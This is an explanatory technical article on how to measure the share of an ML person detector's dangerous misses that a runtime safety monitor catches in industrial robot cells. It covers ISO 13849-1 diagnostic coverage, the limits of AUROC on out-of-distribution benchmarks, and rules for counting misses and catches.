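# Measuring what fraction of person-detector failures a runtime monitor catches

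## The quantity to be measured and its place in a safety calculation

A person detector is software that finds people in a camera image or a laser scan and reports where they are. In a factory it can take over part of the job that fences and light barriers have traditionally done, which is to keep moving machines from hurting workers. Modern detectors use machine learning to learn what a person looks like from many labelled pictures, rather than following explicit rules. Such detectors sometimes miss someone. A runtime monitor is a second component that runs beside the detector and raises an alarm when the detector's output looks unreliable, so that the machine slows down or stops. The protection it adds depends on its coverage, which is the share of the detector's dangerous misses that it catches. Engineers can estimate coverage by testing.

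### A robot cell with a detector and a monitor

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describe a cell of this kind at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A robot arm stands in the middle of a production hall. Workers walk around it freely, sometimes carrying boxes, and driverless vehicles bring goods. Three ceiling cameras cover the area from different angles. When the detector reports a person, the arm makes a safety stop. When it reports only a vehicle, the arm keeps working, because the designers do not count a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard. The practical reason for using a learned detector is that a light barrier would stop the arm for every delivery.

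Mobile robots raise the same problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example the traditional safety rule for a mobile platform, which compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. The rule is easy to implement, but it treats a pallet and a person alike. A plant that wants its robots to pass close to pallets and still stop for people needs a detector that can tell the two apart, and it has to accept that the detector will sometimes miss a person.

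Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the misses they found into three groups. Some workers were partly hidden, for instance by a box they were carrying. Some were in an unusual pose, such as bending down to tie a shoe. Others looked unlike the people in the training pictures, such as a worker in a fire-protection suit. On a test set that the team had filled with such cases, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about 25%.

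The monitor runs alongside this detector without changing it. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they observe the input image, the activity inside the neural network, or the network's output. Five kinds are most common in practice.

- An uncertainty score measures how unsure the network is, for instance by running it several times with random connections switched off and checking how far the answers spread.
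- An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data the current image is, for instance by checking whether neurons respond more strongly or weakly than they ever did in training.
- A second detector looks for people, or for anything that moves, by a different method. The Fraunhofer cell has one, a motion-detection algorithm from classical image processing that involves no learning.
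- A plausibility check compares the output with simple facts about the world, such as that a worker who was in the middle of the hall a moment ago cannot have vanished.
- A learned failure predictor is a model that engineers train to recognise the conditions under which the detector goes wrong, often from the activity in the detector's own layers.

Many detectors attach a confidence value only to the people they report. To catch misses, an uncertainty monitor therefore has to score the whole image or the weak candidates that the detector discarded.

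An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the detector's training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures and then given images of people in winter clothes. Fog, unfamiliar lighting or a failing camera sensor can produce OOD inputs too.

### Four outcomes and the definition of coverage

A dangerous miss is a person in the protected zone whom the detector fails to report for long enough that the machine could reach them. A trip is a monitor alarm that makes the machine stop or slow down. A dangerous miss may or may not occur, and the monitor may or may not trip, so there are four possible outcomes.

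| | Monitor trips in time | Monitor does not trip in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous miss** | Caught miss | Uncaught miss |
| **No dangerous miss** | False trip | Normal running |

Coverage concerns only the top row:

C = P(trip in time | dangerous miss)

The vertical bar means "given that". To estimate C, a tester collects dangerous misses, counts how many the monitor caught, and divides by the total. The words "in time" matter because a stop takes time and people move. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a worker walks another 0.8 metres if the trip comes half a second late.

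The monitor's coverage is easily confused with the share of people whom the person detector and monitor find between them. Suppose the motion detector, acting as the monitor in the Fraunhofer cell, had picked up 1,500 of the 1,897 people whom the person detector missed, and count all 1,897 misses as dangerous. The two components together would have found 95% of the people in the test set, but the monitor's coverage would have been 79%. The combined figure overstates the monitor's contribution because it includes everyone the person detector found without help. Kurzidem and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,897 the motion detector did pick up, so the actual coverage can't be calculated.

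The other is the share of trips that are genuine. Suppose a detector has ten dangerous misses in 10,000 hours of operation, and the monitor catches nine of them but also trips falsely once every eight-hour shift. Its coverage is 90%, but it produces 1,250 false trips, so fewer than 1% of all its trips respond to a real miss. Operators would reasonably regard it as a nuisance.

### From coverage to a rate of uncaught misses

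A safety calculation needs to know how often something dangerous happens per hour of operation. Call the rate of dangerous misses λ. Over T hours the detector produces λT of them on average. The monitor fails to catch a fraction 1 − C, which leaves λT(1 − C), and dividing by T gives

rate of uncaught misses = λ × (1 − C)

The formula does not require the misses to be independent of one another, but C must be the average over the misses that this detector produces in this plant. A coverage figure does not automatically carry over to another detector, because the dependability of each part is not enough to predict the dependability of the pair, as Popov and Strigini showed for programs with a checking component in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010).

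Suppose a detector produces one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours and the monitor has C = 0.9. The rate of uncaught misses is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per hour, or one per 10,000 hours. In a cell that runs around the clock for a year (8,760 hours), the detector would on average produce about nine dangerous misses, and the monitor would fail to catch slightly fewer than one of them.

Whether that rate is good enough depends on the target. ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions into five performance levels by how often they fail dangerously per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues chose level b for their detector, which they take to mean fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. If every uncaught miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate in the example above is ten times too high. The plant could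 raise coverage from 0.9 to above 0.99, or find a detector that misses a little under a tenth as often and hope that the monitor catches the same share of the remaining misses. Small gains matter a great deal when coverage is already high, because going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the rate of uncaught misses.

The miss rate λ must be an hourly rate, but test results are usually per image. Kurzidem and colleagues try to resolve this mismatch by combining nine consecutive frames. If the detector misses a person in 25.18% of frames, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.2518⁹, about four in a million, which is below 10⁻⁵. They add that this works only if the frames are statistically independent, and frames are not independent when a worker crouches behind a box for three seconds.

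The units also differ, because four in a million is a probability per group of nine frames and the target is a frequency per hour. At an assumed ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. Even with perfect independence, a person who stayed in view would go undetected through an entire group about once in sixty hours. The test images were deliberately hard, so this rate is not a prediction for a real plant, but converting from groups of frames to hours changes the figure several thousandfold.

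### Diagnostic coverage in the standards

Functional safety engineers already have a name for a closely related quantity. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect. Doug Nix, a machinery-safety consultant, sets out the two rates in IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a slide presentation on the standard:

DC = λ_DD / λ_Dtotal

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics can detect, and λ_Dtotal is the rate of all dangerous failures. If the failures are dangerous misses and the diagnostics are the runtime monitor, the ratio λ_DD/λ_Dtotal is C.

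ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) is the fourth and current edition of ISO 13849-1. It replaced the 2015 edition, and *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, still uses it. The standard sorts diagnostic coverage into four bands, which the last column below applies to the detector with one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours.

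| Band | Diagnostic coverage | Uncaught misses in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 60% | more than 1 per 2,500 hours |
| Low | 60% to below 90% | from 1 per 2,500 down to 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Medium | 90% to below 99% | from 1 per 10,000 down to 1 per 100,000 hours |
| High | 99% and above | 1 per 100,000 hours or fewer |

The coverage bands determine which control architectures a designer may claim. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a Category 2 system, which has a single channel plus test equipment, needs at least low coverage (60%) in each part of the channel. Category 4, the most demanding, needs high coverage (99%). A tester needs more recorded misses to support a claim to a higher band.

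Category 2 also has a timing rule, similar to the "in time" in the definition of C. The tests must run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or run at the moment of need and prevent the hazard. A monitor that checks every frame would have to meet the second condition. The test equipment must also be reliable enough that its mean time to dangerous failure exceeds half that of the channel it tests. This matters for a runtime monitor because testers measure C on a working monitor, and one that has silently crashed catches nothing. ISO classes monitoring systems used for diagnostics as safety-related parts themselves.

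For ordinary hardware, designers can analyse how a component can fail and then take an estimate of diagnostic coverage from an annex of the standard that lists typical test measures. An uncertainty score has no comparable record, so its coverage has to be measured by experiment. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht propose running the detector and its score on a test set and counting how many faults the score caught and how many it missed. They reason that a fault is either present or absent, so the useful question about an uncertainty score is how often it reveals a fault when it passes a threshold.

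They also argue that a network's errors resemble random failures, because engineers cannot predict how it will react to a slightly shifted pedestrian. But it is disputed whether the term "diagnostic coverage" may apply to a learned model, whose errors are not random hardware faults. The 2023 edition does not settle this. According to Nix's slides, its software clause allows artificial intelligence in safety-related controls but adds no AI-specific requirements.

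### Operating point, false trips and AUROC

Most monitors produce a score, but the machine needs a yes-or-no signal, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the monitor trips. With a high threshold, a hypothetical monitor might catch 70 of 100 recorded misses and cause one false trip a week. With a lower threshold, it might catch 90 and cause one false trip per shift. Each threshold, together with the coverage and false-trip rate it produces, is an operating point. A coverage figure means little without the false-trip rate, since a monitor that trips continuously has 100% coverage but stops all production.

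A false trip is a trip when there was no dangerous miss. It injures nobody directly, but it stops production, and people who face needless stops have a reason to bypass the device. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function. A false alarm, such as reporting a coat on a hook as a person, may also stop the robot, but it is the detector's error rather than the monitor's.

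Researchers often summarise a score's performance over all thresholds with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases that the score flags against the share of good cases that it flags by mistake, with one point for each threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A score that is pure noise gets 0.5, and one that separates the cases perfectly gets 1. Because calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, researchers can compare two monitors before anyone has chosen an operating point for either.

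## Why AUROC on out-of-distribution benchmarks does not give coverage

Many papers on runtime monitors report an AUROC calculated on an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark. An AUROC of 0.95 on such a benchmark does not mean that the monitor would catch about 95% of a detector's dangerous misses, for two independent reasons. First, the benchmark measures whether the monitor flags unusual inputs, not whether it flags misses. Second, AUROC averages over every threshold, including those at which the robot would stop every few seconds.

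### Unusual inputs and missed people

Researchers build an OOD benchmark by combining ordinary images from the same source as the training data with strange ones, which they take from a different collection or make by adding noise, blur or fog to ordinary images. AUROC on such a benchmark measures how well the monitor's scores separate the strange images from the ordinary ones. The calculation doesn't include the detector's mistakes, so if engineers replaced the detector with one that missed twice as many people, the images that the monitor should flag would stay the same.

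Detectors tend to get worse as images move away from their training data, but they can also miss people in ordinary images and find everyone in unusual ones. Suppose a worker crouches behind a box, in normal light, in a hall that looks just like the training pictures, and the detector misses him. A perfect OOD monitor would not trip, because nothing about the image is unusual. Now suppose someone opens a loading door and sunlight makes the image brighter than any in the training set, but the detector still finds everyone. A perfect OOD monitor would give a false trip.

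*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the bright-image case with a classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier labelled 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% after they were brightened by a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. No point on this scale obviously separates ordinary images from strange ones. A monitor that flagged every image at a factor of 2 would reject about four correct answers for every error.

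Both mismatches may be present in the results of Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. Their monitor checks whether neurons in a street-scene detector respond within the range seen in training. It flagged all 200 images from two other driving datasets, one of which also shows streets in a German city, but they don't report whether the detector made mistakes on those images. When they added faint noise to familiar images, the detector found far fewer objects, but the monitor flagged only 7% or 9% of the images, depending on which layer it watched, compared with 3% or 6% without the noise. The team considers this noise less critical because the detector still found large objects, but a distant or crouching worker may appear small.

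Out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks also contain mislabelled images. *In or Out?* (2023) reports a hand check of popular OOD sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In two of the sets, more than half of the sampled images showed objects from ImageNet classes, which were supposed to be absent. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports a recheck of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which benchmarks treat as in-distribution, and found that 2,597 fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

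Most monitors are nevertheless designed to detect unusual inputs. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitors and the events each one captures. Ten capture OOD inputs, new classes or a shift in conditions. Only one, for detectors that use laser data, captures missed objects.

### The errors that a perfect OOD monitor lets through

Guérin and colleagues tested how much safety a perfect OOD monitor would provide. They used three datasets of small labelled images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) as in-distribution data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine showed objects from classes the classifier had not learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the in-distribution images, and three contained adversarial images, which have tiny changes designed to make the network fail. They ran each of the 27 OOD sets with two network architectures, DenseNet and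 ResNet, for 54 scenarios in all.

The team used the benchmark's labels to simulate a perfect OOD monitor, one that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every in-distribution one. Its AUROC on the benchmark would be 1. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it rejected, and all the errors it missed were on in-distribution images. When the out-of-distribution images came from unfamiliar classes, the median share of errors rejected over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the scenarios. The share rejected was lower still for altered images and adversarial images.

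The simulated monitor also rejected many correct predictions on altered and adversarial images. This could not happen with unfamiliar classes, because a classifier cannot correctly label a class it never learned.

Even 0.93 is probably too high for the OOD approach, because benchmarks contain a much larger share of strange images than a plant would have. If a classifier is wrong on every strange image and on 5% of ordinary ones, it makes 10,500 errors in a benchmark with 10,000 images of each kind. A perfect OOD monitor catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. In a plant where one image in a hundred is strange, the same classifier makes 59,500 errors in a million images, 49,500 of them on ordinary images, and the same monitor catches only 17% of the errors.

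Choosing a monitor by its score on OOD benchmarks can miss the one that catches the most errors. One study compared six published monitors in 54 scenarios, scoring each on how well it detected OOD images and on how well it detected the classifier's errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the neuron activations from training and rejects any image that falls outside it, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the OOD scoring.

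The team concludes that researchers should score monitors directly on the network's errors. This takes little extra work, because the test images already have labels to compare with the network's answers.

### Object detectors

Guérin and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which give one answer per image. A person detector has to find any number of people, and when it misses someone it may produce no output for that person. This makes out-of-distribution benchmarks for detectors even less informative about misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed this for the benchmark that it describes as the only one in use for the task. That benchmark counts every box the detector draws in the in-distribution images as correct and every box in the out-of-distribution images as wrong, on the assumption that the out-of-distribution images contain nothing the detector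 was trained to find.

Some of the out-of-distribution images contained people. When the detector correctly drew a box around one of them, the benchmark counted the box as an error and the monitor's flag as a success. Many of the images also produced no boxes. For a detector trained on driving scenes, 59% of the images in one set produced no detection above its confidence threshold, so the published scores for that set are based on about 40% of its images. Likewise, if the detector misses a person and draws no box, there is nothing to score, so a monitor could fail to catch every such miss and still have a perfect AUROC.

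Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured the link between strangeness and missed people directly. They ran a standard detector, YOLOv8, on 2,693 everyday photographs and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it. They then checked whether three established OOD scores could tell the unsafe images from the safe ones:

- GRAM compares correlations inside the network with the range they had in training, and reached an AUROC of 52.5%.
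- ViM measures how far the network's internal features depart from the main patterns in the training data, and reached 53.3%.
- KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image, and reached 54.3%.

All three OOD scores barely beat pure noise. The team's explanation is that a detector's failures on ordinary images may have nothing to do with novelty. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the OOD scores, which come from image classification and were trained only on safe images, whereas the team's monitor, which reached 92.9%, was trained on labelled misses. But OOD benchmarks usually evaluate scores trained without examples of misses.

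*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of monitor on a detector that finds runways in images taken during landing. The OOD monitor flags images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of visual disorder) or amount of edges. The other monitor looks for errors by comparing activations near the detector's output with those from correct detections in training. An image counts as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that wasn't there. The table shows the share of wrong images and the share of right images that each monitor flagged, calculated from the proportions in the paper.

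| Test images | Images the detector got wrong | OOD monitor flagged | Activation monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 20% of wrong, 19% of right | 20% of wrong, 8% of right |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% of wrong, 94% of right | 27% of wrong, 13% of right |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% of wrong, 22% of right | 16% of wrong, 18% of right |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% of wrong, 100% of right | 6% of wrong, 46% of right |

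On the uncorrupted images, the OOD monitor flagged the detector's failures and its correct results at almost the same rate. Flagging a fifth of the images at random would have worked about as well. In heavy fog, the monitor flagged nearly every image, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. This would raise the monitor's score on an OOD benchmark, which counts every foggy image as out-of-distribution.

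### How AUROC hides coverage at a usable threshold

Even if a team avoids these problems and its monitor gets an AUROC of 0.95 on real dangerous misses, the team still cannot tell what fraction of misses the monitor will catch in operation. A simple model shows how much that fraction can differ from the AUROC.

Let the monitor's scores on normal frames follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let its scores on frames with a dangerous miss follow a bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards by a distance d. If we draw one frame of each kind at random, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

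AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a value from the standard bell curve falls below x. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d/√2 = 1.645, so d = 2.33. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold t, then

false-alarm rate per frame = 1 − Φ(t)

C = Φ(d − t)

A low false-alarm rate requires a high t, and coverage drops below one half once t exceeds d. The last column of the table assumes a camera running at ten frames a second.

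| False-alarm rate per frame | Threshold t | Coverage | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 | 95% | 0.4 seconds |
| 5% | 1.64 | 75% | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% | 100 seconds |
| 3.5 in a million | 4.49 | 1.5% | one eight-hour shift |

An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 frames, so one false alarm per shift is a rate of about 3.5 per million frames. Each plant sets its own limit on false alarms, but few could tolerate a stop every 100 seconds, and even at that rate this monitor catches less than a quarter of the detector's misses. At one false alarm per shift, it catches about one miss in 65.

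These figures depend on the shape of the curves, and real scores seldom follow bell curves. The shape matters most in the far tail, where a usable threshold lies. A second monitor could score 90% of misses above every normal frame but be unable to distinguish the other 10% from normal frames. Its AUROC would also be 0.95 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), but at one false alarm per shift it would catch 90% of the misses, compared with 1.5% for the bell-curve monitor.

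Monitors with the same AUROC can differ this much because AUROC is the area under the ROC curve across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.001 to the total. A plant would operate the monitor only in that range.

Papers on OOD detection often report FPR95 alongside AUROC. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. If the bad cases are the positives, it is the share of good cases the monitor flags by mistake when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the bad ones. For the bell-curve monitor, FPR95 is 25%, which means a false alarm every 0.4 seconds (top row of the table). A plant has to start from a very low false-alarm rate and accept whatever coverage results, so FPR95 describes the wrong part of the curve for it.

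FPR95 can rank monitors in the wrong order. To flag 95% of misses, the second monitor must flag half of the 10% that it scores like normal frames, and therefore half of all normal frames too. Its FPR95 is 50%, twice the bell-curve monitor's, although it is far better at any threshold a plant could use.

Some researchers count the ordinary inputs as positives instead. Montoya and colleagues set their thresholds so that 95% of ordinary detections pass. FPR95 is then the share of bad cases that also pass, which seems closer to a rate of uncaught misses. But this version fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a monitor that checks ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

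### The use that OOD tests still have

Supporters of OOD testing can reply that a plant cannot collect real misses in every condition before it starts up. It may have no footage of smoke in the hall or of a failing camera sensor, but testers can simulate these conditions and check whether the monitor reacts.

The runway experiment supports this reply. In heavy noise the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the activation monitor flagged only 6% of those, because the noise disturbed the activations that the monitor uses. On uncorrupted images, the activation monitor had looked better than the OOD monitor. The OOD monitor flagged every noisy image and would have stopped the system. Zimmermann and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction. When they moved from everyday photographs to unfamiliar material such as sketches, paintings and bad weather, KNN's AUROC for images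 with missed people rose from 54.3% to 68.9% and ViM's rose from 53.3% to 66.2%, but GRAM's did not improve.

How far the reply holds depends partly on which unusual conditions the testers think of. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a tool for comparing monitors, tested 19 of them on a network that reads handwritten digits. GradNorm had the best AUROC on images with added noise, at 89%. On images with inverted colours its AUROC was 0%, so it rated practically every inverted image as more normal than the ordinary ones. A good result on noise therefore doesn't justify confidence about smoke. Similarly, in the runway results, medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor flagged the images the detector got wrong less often than the ones it got right.

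The number of false trips also depends on how often the condition occurs. Dario and colleagues accept that their OOD monitor rejects many good images in fog, because they consider such conditions rare in practice. That argument is fair for a camera that fails once a year, but much weaker if steam from a washing station drifts across the camera every hour.

If testers also run the detector on the same images and record which people it misses, they can calculate the monitor's coverage for one condition, such as fog. Guérin and colleagues recommend including out-of-distribution images in error-based tests for this reason, and note that most existing OOD sets already have the labels needed to identify misses. To include the fog figure in the plant's overall C, someone still has to estimate what share of the dangerous misses will happen in fog.

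## Deciding what counts as a dangerous miss and what counts as a catch

To score a monitor on the detector's errors, a tester needs a recording, a reference that shows where people were, and rules for counting misses and catches. Different rules can give the same monitor very different coverage on the same recording.

### Matching the detector's boxes to people

A matching rule decides whether a box that the detector drew is close enough to a person's true position to count as having found them. The usual measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector's box and the reference box share, divided by the area that they cover together. Feifel, Franke and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, count a pedestrian as found if the IoU is above 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways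 by a fraction s of its width, then

IoU = (1 − s)/(1 + s)

which reaches 0.5 when s is one third. For a person 50 cm wide, a sideways error of 17 cm is enough to turn a detection into a miss.

Some of these misses would be harmless. Suppose a worker stands behind a crate and the detector draws a box around the upper half of his body, while the reference box covers all of him. The IoU is 0.5, so the rule records a miss, although the robot would have stopped. In *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, Hoss (2023) describes a car whose sensors detect only the rear end of a truck. That is the part the car has to avoid, but common matching rules may still count the truck as missed.

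The alternative is to measure the distance on the ground between the reported and the true position. According to Hoss, the tracking benchmark of the nuScenes driving dataset accepts errors of up to 2 metres. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car's emergency brake, requires the detector to place pedestrians within 50 cm. In a robot cell, a detector with a 2-metre error could report that a worker standing next to the arm is outside the protected zone. A sensible limit is the smallest error that would change what the machine does.

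In the Fraunhofer cell, any reported person stops the arm, so the label matters far more than the position. If the detector reports a worker as a vehicle, the arm keeps moving and the tester has to record a miss, although Hoss notes that some tests would count this as a detection with the wrong label. When the detector draws one box around two workers standing close together, a rule that allows each box to match only one person produces a miss, but the second worker is in no danger from the arm because it has already stopped for the first.

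### The detector's confidence threshold

A detector reports only the candidate boxes whose confidence is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more boxes where there is no person. It also changes which misses are left for the monitor to catch, which can affect coverage substantially.

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses 100 people, and 60 of them have a discarded candidate box with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.5. A monitor that trips on these boxes catches those 60 misses, so its coverage is 60%. If engineers lower the detector's threshold to 0.2, the detector finds the 60 people itself. The monitor catches none of the remaining 40, so its coverage drops to zero, although 40 misses go uncaught in both cases. Engineers therefore have to measure coverage at the threshold the plant will use and report it with the detector's miss rate at that threshold.

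Feifel and colleagues suggest finding the threshold at which the detector misses the fewest nearby pedestrians and treating it as an upper limit, because lowering it further cannot cause new misses among those pedestrians. Some benchmarks avoid choosing a single threshold. The nuScenes scores, for example, average over 40 thresholds, which is useful for ranking detectors but doesn't produce a definite list of misses for testing a monitor.

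### Where a miss is dangerous

Most people a camera can see are too far from the machine to be hurt. Feifel and colleagues set the boundary for a car at its braking distance, which they put at 22 metres at 30 km/h, including safety margins and 0.4 seconds of processing. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in their camera images, so they counted clearly visible pedestrians at least that tall in the image as foreground. Only 348 of the 2,549 pedestrians in their test set qualified.

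The choice of pedestrians to count affected which detector looked best. Of the four designs the team trained, the one with the worst average miss rate on the standard selection of pedestrians (11.6%) had the second-best rate on foreground pedestrians (4.5%), although the foreground differences could be due to chance. The standard selection also left out some people standing directly in front of the car, because it excludes anyone whose labels suggest they are too heavily hidden.

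The foreground rule would not work unchanged in a factory. A worker bending down beside the robot may be less than 190 pixels high, so the rule would place him in the background. A worker half hidden by the box he is carrying would not count as clearly visible. The Fraunhofer detector missed people in both of these situations, so a plant should define its zone by position on the floor and count everyone inside it, however little of them the camera sees.

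*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) shows how much a narrower definition of a miss can change the result. The monitor uses weather, light and image quality to predict whether a street-scene detector is likely to fail. The team scored it once on all missed objects and once only on missed cars directly ahead. By the broad definition, roughly four in ten images contained a miss, and the published scores imply that the monitor caught 4% of them. By the narrow definition, about one image in 200 contained a miss, or roughly a dozen images, and the monitor caught none. The team argues that the monitor could add little because the test covered only conditions in which the detector usually works, and stresses that it rarely raised needless alarms.

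### How long a miss must last

A person whom the detector loses for a single frame is usually safe, because the machine cannot reach them in a tenth of a second. How long a miss can safely last depends on the person's distance from the machine. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to stop. He covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the arm must begin stopping before he comes within 0.8 metres of its reach. If the detector loses him at 2 metres, it has 1.2 metres, or 0.75 seconds, in which to find him again. At ten frames a second, that is seven frames. If it loses him at 1 metre, it has one frame. The tester must either calculate the limit separately for each miss or use the limit for the worst position throughout the cell.

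A detector can miss an object for longer before the miss becomes dangerous if the car's software tracks objects across frames. The safety case in *The missing link* (2021) considers a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped vehicle. It uses a physical model and simulations to derive that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, could cause a crash in the worst case. The car's tracking software drops an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, so the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to interrupt braking for that long. The safety case counts any 14 missed frames during the approach as dangerous, even if they are not consecutive. This includes some harmless patterns, such as two separate groups of nine.

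Other tests set a tolerance without deriving it for each situation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector misses any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame (20%). At ten frames a second, each sequence lasts half a second.

A tester can weight misses by how dangerous they are instead of classing each one as dangerous or harmless. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) calculates a weight for each object from its distance, how close it and the vehicle would come to each other, and how soon. Weighting avoids arbitrary cut-offs, such as one that counts a miss at 1.99 metres in full but ignores one at 2.01 metres. However, the formula for the rate of uncaught misses, λ × (1 − C), needs a count of events per hour, which a sum of weights does not provide.

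### Frames, people and episodes

After listing the missed people, the tester can count them in three ways. The invented log below covers an eight-hour shift with a camera running at ten frames a second. Every miss in it lasts long enough to be dangerous.

| Worker | Episodes | Missed frames | Missed frames with an alarm | Episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crouching by a pallet | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
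| B, walking back and forth behind a rack | 5 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| C, carrying a large box | 2 | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 400 | 335 | 3 |

Coverage is 84% counted by frame (335 out of 400) and 38% counted by episode (3 out of 8). Counted by person, it is 100% if one catch per worker is enough, because every worker had at least one. It is 33% if the monitor has to catch every episode, because it did so only for worker A.

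The episode is the right unit for the safety calculation, because each episode is a new chance for the machine to hit someone. In the log, the detector produced one dangerous miss per hour and the monitor failed to catch five in eight hours, or 0.63 per hour. Putting the frame figure of 84% into the formula gives 0.16 uncaught misses per hour, about a quarter of the real rate. The frame figure is so high because worker A's one long episode supplied three quarters of the frames. Frames from one episode are also nearly identical, so 400 frames are much weaker evidence than 400 separate misses.

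Counting frames can also reward a late alarm. If the detector misses a worker for 30 seconds and the monitor raises its alarm after three seconds, the monitor gets credit for 90% of the frames, although the arm could have reached the worker before the alarm began.

Counting episodes requires a rule for flicker. If the detector finds worker B for one frame in the middle of a long gap, a strict count gives two episodes. Hoss describes the same ambiguity in tests of tracking software, where a single missed frame can split one person's path into two. A practical rule for a robot cell is to start a new episode only if the machine would have stopped in between, so a one-frame detection that the control software ignores does not end the episode.

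### When a trip earns credit

The credit window is the period in which a trip counts as a catch of a particular miss. It should close at the last moment when a stop would still prevent contact. For the worker whom the detector loses at 2 metres, it closes 0.75 seconds after the miss begins. A trip before the miss should count only if the machine is still stopped, or still slow enough to be safe, when the worker comes within reach.

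Processing time uses up part of this window. Hoss points out that many tests timestamp each output with the moment the sensor took the image, which hides the computing time. Some monitors run a neural network several times on every image, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that this can make them too slow for real-time use. If a monitor takes 0.3 seconds to produce a result, only 0.45 of the 0.75 seconds remain. The tester should therefore record when the stop signal reaches the machine.

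A monitor may also trip in time for reasons unrelated to the missed person. Suppose the detector misses a worker crouching in one corner while sunlight from a loading door trips the monitor. The arm stops and the worker is safe, but on a cloudy day the monitor may not react to him at all. If the monitor gives a location, as a second person detector does, the tester can require it to match the worker's position. For monitors that assess only the whole image, as many do, the tester can repeat the scene with the loading door closed. If the detector now finds the worker, the sunlight caused both the miss and the trip, and the trip counts as a catch. If the detector still misses him, the trip was a coincidence.

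### Catches by chance

Repeating every scene is expensive, but the number of coincidences can be estimated. Suppose a monitor trips at random r times per hour, without any connection to what the detector does. The chance that at least one trip falls into a credit window of w hours is

P = 1 − e^(−rw)

With 360 trips per hour and a ten-second window, rw is 1 and P is 63%, so a useless monitor would be credited with catching nearly two thirds of the misses.

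| Random trips | 10-second window | 1-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 360 per hour | 63% | 9.5% |
| 60 per hour | 15% | 1.7% |
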